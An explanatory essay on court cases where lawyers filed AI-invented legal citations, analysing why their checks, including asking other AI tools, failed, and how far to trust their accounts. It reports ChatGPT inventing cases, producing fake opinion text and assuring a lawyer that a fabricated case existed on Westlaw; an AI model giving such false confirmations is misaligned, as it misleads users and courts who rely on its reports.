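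*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes two accounts that Schwartz gave of asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was real. Undated screenshots show ChatGPT replying that it was, and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. In May, Schwartz gave the court these screenshots as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him. In June, he said he had asked the question only after a court order of 4 May, when he already suspected that the case was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel, the judge, called these explanations "shifting and contradictory". If the June version is true, ChatGPT's assurance came two months after the brief and made Schwartz less confident in the case, contrary to the usual account that he believed it.

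An earlier check should have exposed the invention. Schwartz testified that he had looked up the citation for *Varghese* and couldn't find the case. He seemed to mean before the brief was filed, although Castel allowed that he might have meant before a second filing in April. Schwartz told himself that the decision might be unpublished, under appeal, or hard to access. But the citation was to page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, a series of published decisions, and a different case is on that page. Failing to find *Varghese* there was strong evidence that it didn't exist.

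So the check worked, but Schwartz dismissed the result. He had found two of ChatGPT's other cases on Fastcase, which may have made him more likely to believe the rest existed.

Schwartz then dismissed further warnings. Avianca's lawyers wrote on 15 March that they couldn't find most of the cases, and in April the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They submitted text that ChatGPT had written. According to *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, ChatGPT answered "Certainly!" when Schwartz asked it for the *Varghese* opinion. Reading the opinion could also have shown him that it was fake, because it begins as Susan Varghese's claim over a man's death and turns into Anish Varghese's claim over an overbooked flight. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and found that Schwartz had deliberately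 avoided confirming what he had good reason to suspect.

### Noland v. Land of the Free

In *Noland v. Land* (2025), Amir Mostafavi represented Sylvia Noland in an appeal over her pay and working conditions. He told the court that he had drafted the briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He filed the enhanced versions without reading them. The California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated and fined him $10,000.

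Most of the cases were real, so Mostafavi would have had to open the decisions, not just look up their names, to find the false quotations. The brief quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that decision. It also quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on summary judgment (deciding a case without a trial), but that decision never mentions summary judgment.

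The table shows which checks can expose which mistakes.

| Mistake in the brief | Look up the citation | Search the decision for the quoted words | Read the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Exposes it | No decision to search | No decision to read |
| Real case, invented quotation | Misses it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Real case that doesn't support the argument | Misses it | Misses it if the quotation is accurate | Exposes it |

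Mostafavi could probably have caught the problem by looking up a single quotation in the cited decision, since a quotation picked at random had a 91% chance of being false. The opposing lawyers apparently didn't do this either, since they seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court raised them.

We learn less from the case about how well AI tools check each other. Mixon writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that Claude, Gemini and Grok did the checking and "amplified each other's fabrications". Mixon is a managing attorney at the same court, but the judges' opinion says only that Mostafavi relied on those three tools and ChatGPT. It doesn't record what he asked them, what they replied or whether they could look up decisions. We can't calculate a detection rate from this case, because the 21 false quotations are only those left at the end, and the tools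 may have caught others or added some of their own.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In February 2026, a federal judge in New York entered judgment against a company because its lawyer, Steven Feldman, kept filing false citations. Failla's *Opinion and Order* describes three filings with such errors. In the first, a brief from June 2025, 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist.

Feldman testified that he had used AI to review this brief three times. He ran some of its arguments through vLex, a legal research tool with AI features, then used the citation checker Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself. A bar association library offered Westlaw and Lexis, but he said he didn't have time to go there.

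He could have saved most of that time by checking a sample. Looking up five of the 60 cases, chosen at random, would have given him a 75% chance of finding at least one invented case, and looking up ten would have given him a 95% chance.

When another lawyer in the case pointed out the errors, Feldman replied that his tools "do not verify Westlaw citations and did not flag the inaccuracies". By his own account, he had relied on the lack of a warning from tools that could not have warned him about those citations, so it gave him no reason to be more confident in them.

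Feldman described a much better check for a later brief. He said he had put every case into a spreadsheet and downloaded each one from PACER, the federal courts' online records system, except *Himmelstein*, which he already had. The brief still cited a *Himmelstein* decision that doesn't exist. To defend the citation, he sent the judge a screenshot of a Google Scholar search. It showed a real case with almost the same name but a different volume, page, year and area of law. The case he had meant to cite was the first result.

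A search like that can expose an invented citation if the person compares the whole citation with what they find. Someone who expects the case to exist may accept one with a similar name. This may not be how Feldman made the mistake, because he also said he took the screenshot after writing the brief. Failla concluded that AI had produced the citation and that Feldman had failed to verify it.

### A check that the lawyer only assumed

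In August, Capriel (2026) reported in *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations* that a law firm representing the insurer State Farm had admitted to citing nonexistent cases. According to LAist, the lawyer responsible, Jacquelene Robinson, confirmed seven such citations across eight filings. She wrote that she had mistakenly thought her AI tool, Irys, was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription, and that she believed the citations went through an internal check.

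This is Robinson's own account in a court filing, not a judge's finding. If it is accurate, she was reassured by a check that no one had made. Looking up any of the seven cases in Westlaw would have exposed the problem.

### Why asking an AI again may repeat the mistake

A chatbot can invent a case because it has learned the patterns that case names, courts and citations follow. If someone then asks whether the case is real, and the chatbot doesn't look it up, its reply comes from the same patterns that produced the invention. Its first answer is also still in the conversation, which may make it more likely to confirm the case. Starting a new conversation removes that earlier answer, but the chatbot still relies on the same patterns unless it looks the case up.

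Asking a model again can still help when its answer changes, as it did for some people who questioned GPT-3.5 in the earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues. A repeated answer is only weak evidence that a case exists, because the model may give the same answer even if the case is invented.

Checking with a second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If three AI tools each miss half of all false quotations, one in eight gets past all three when their mistakes are unrelated, but half do when they all miss the same ones.

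Different models can be expected to make some of the same errors because developers train them on much of the same public text. If one model accepts an invented quotation as a judge's words, another may well accept it too. Some legal questions can also lead any model to invent cases. The California Court of Appeal cites a ruling for the point that inventions are more likely when few or no real decisions support what the user wants. Schwartz kept asking for cases in which bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing under an air travel treaty, and ChatGPT kept inventing them. A second model would have had just as few real cases to draw on.

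Mixon's conclusion that AI cannot verify AI is too strong. A program can check a citation properly, with or without AI, if it opens the cited decision and compares the quoted words with the text. A person can confirm that the program consulted the decision by asking for a link and opening it.

Buying a newer or more specialised tool doesn't guarantee such a check. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes tests in which GPT-5.1, since superseded, had a hallucination rate of 6.57% for legal citations, worse than early versions of the older GPT-4o. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones that take longer to verify. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's own AI tool.

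### How far to believe the lawyers

People may describe their own checking inaccurately in surveys, and a lawyer facing punishment has a stronger motive to do so. In the two New York cases, the judges could punish the lawyers only if they found bad faith, and Castel wrote that poor and sloppy research would not have been enough. The lawyers therefore stood to benefit from describing an honest check that failed.

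Schwartz first told the court that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research. At the hearing, he conceded that he had done all his research with ChatGPT, apart from a failed attempt to use Fastcase. Feldman claimed that the automated citation check had introduced the errors into his brief, but Failla didn't believe him. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), she wrote that only a few of his many answers were true. The California judges, by contrast, accepted that Mostafavi hadn't known that AI invents citations, and they based their account of his AI checks on what he told them.

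Statements are more believable when they hurt the person who made them. Schwartz admitted that he had searched for *Varghese* and found nothing, and Castel used the admission as evidence of bad faith. Feldman's admission that he had not fully checked his citations is credible for the same reason. Records made at the time are better evidence than such admissions. Schwartz gave the court the history of his prompts, which shows how he asked for the cases. If his screenshots had been dated, they would also have shown when he asked whether *Varghese* was real.

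### The checks that courts never see

Fortune (2026) reported in May that lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 1,300 cases worldwide in which a court or tribunal had commented on material invented by AI in legal filings. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 cases in US federal courts in the first three months of 2026. The true number is higher because, as the Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out, most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw.

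Even a complete count of court cases with invented citations would not show how often checks fail. It would include lawyers who never checked, and leave out those who found an invented case and deleted it before filing.

Judging checks by these court cases can make checking look much worse than it is. Suppose 2,000 draft briefs each contain one invented citation. Half of the lawyers use a check that catches 95% of invented citations, and the other half use one that catches 5%. The first group files 50 briefs with an invented citation, and the second files 950. If courts notice the same share of each group's invented citations, 95% of the resulting court cases will involve the weak check, even though only half of the lawyers used it.

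The cases show that a lawyer can run a check and still file invented citations. It is less clear whether the check made the lawyer more confident. Schwartz testified, "I just never thought it could be made up." If that is true, he was already certain that *Varghese* was real when he searched for it, and finding nothing didn't make him doubt it.
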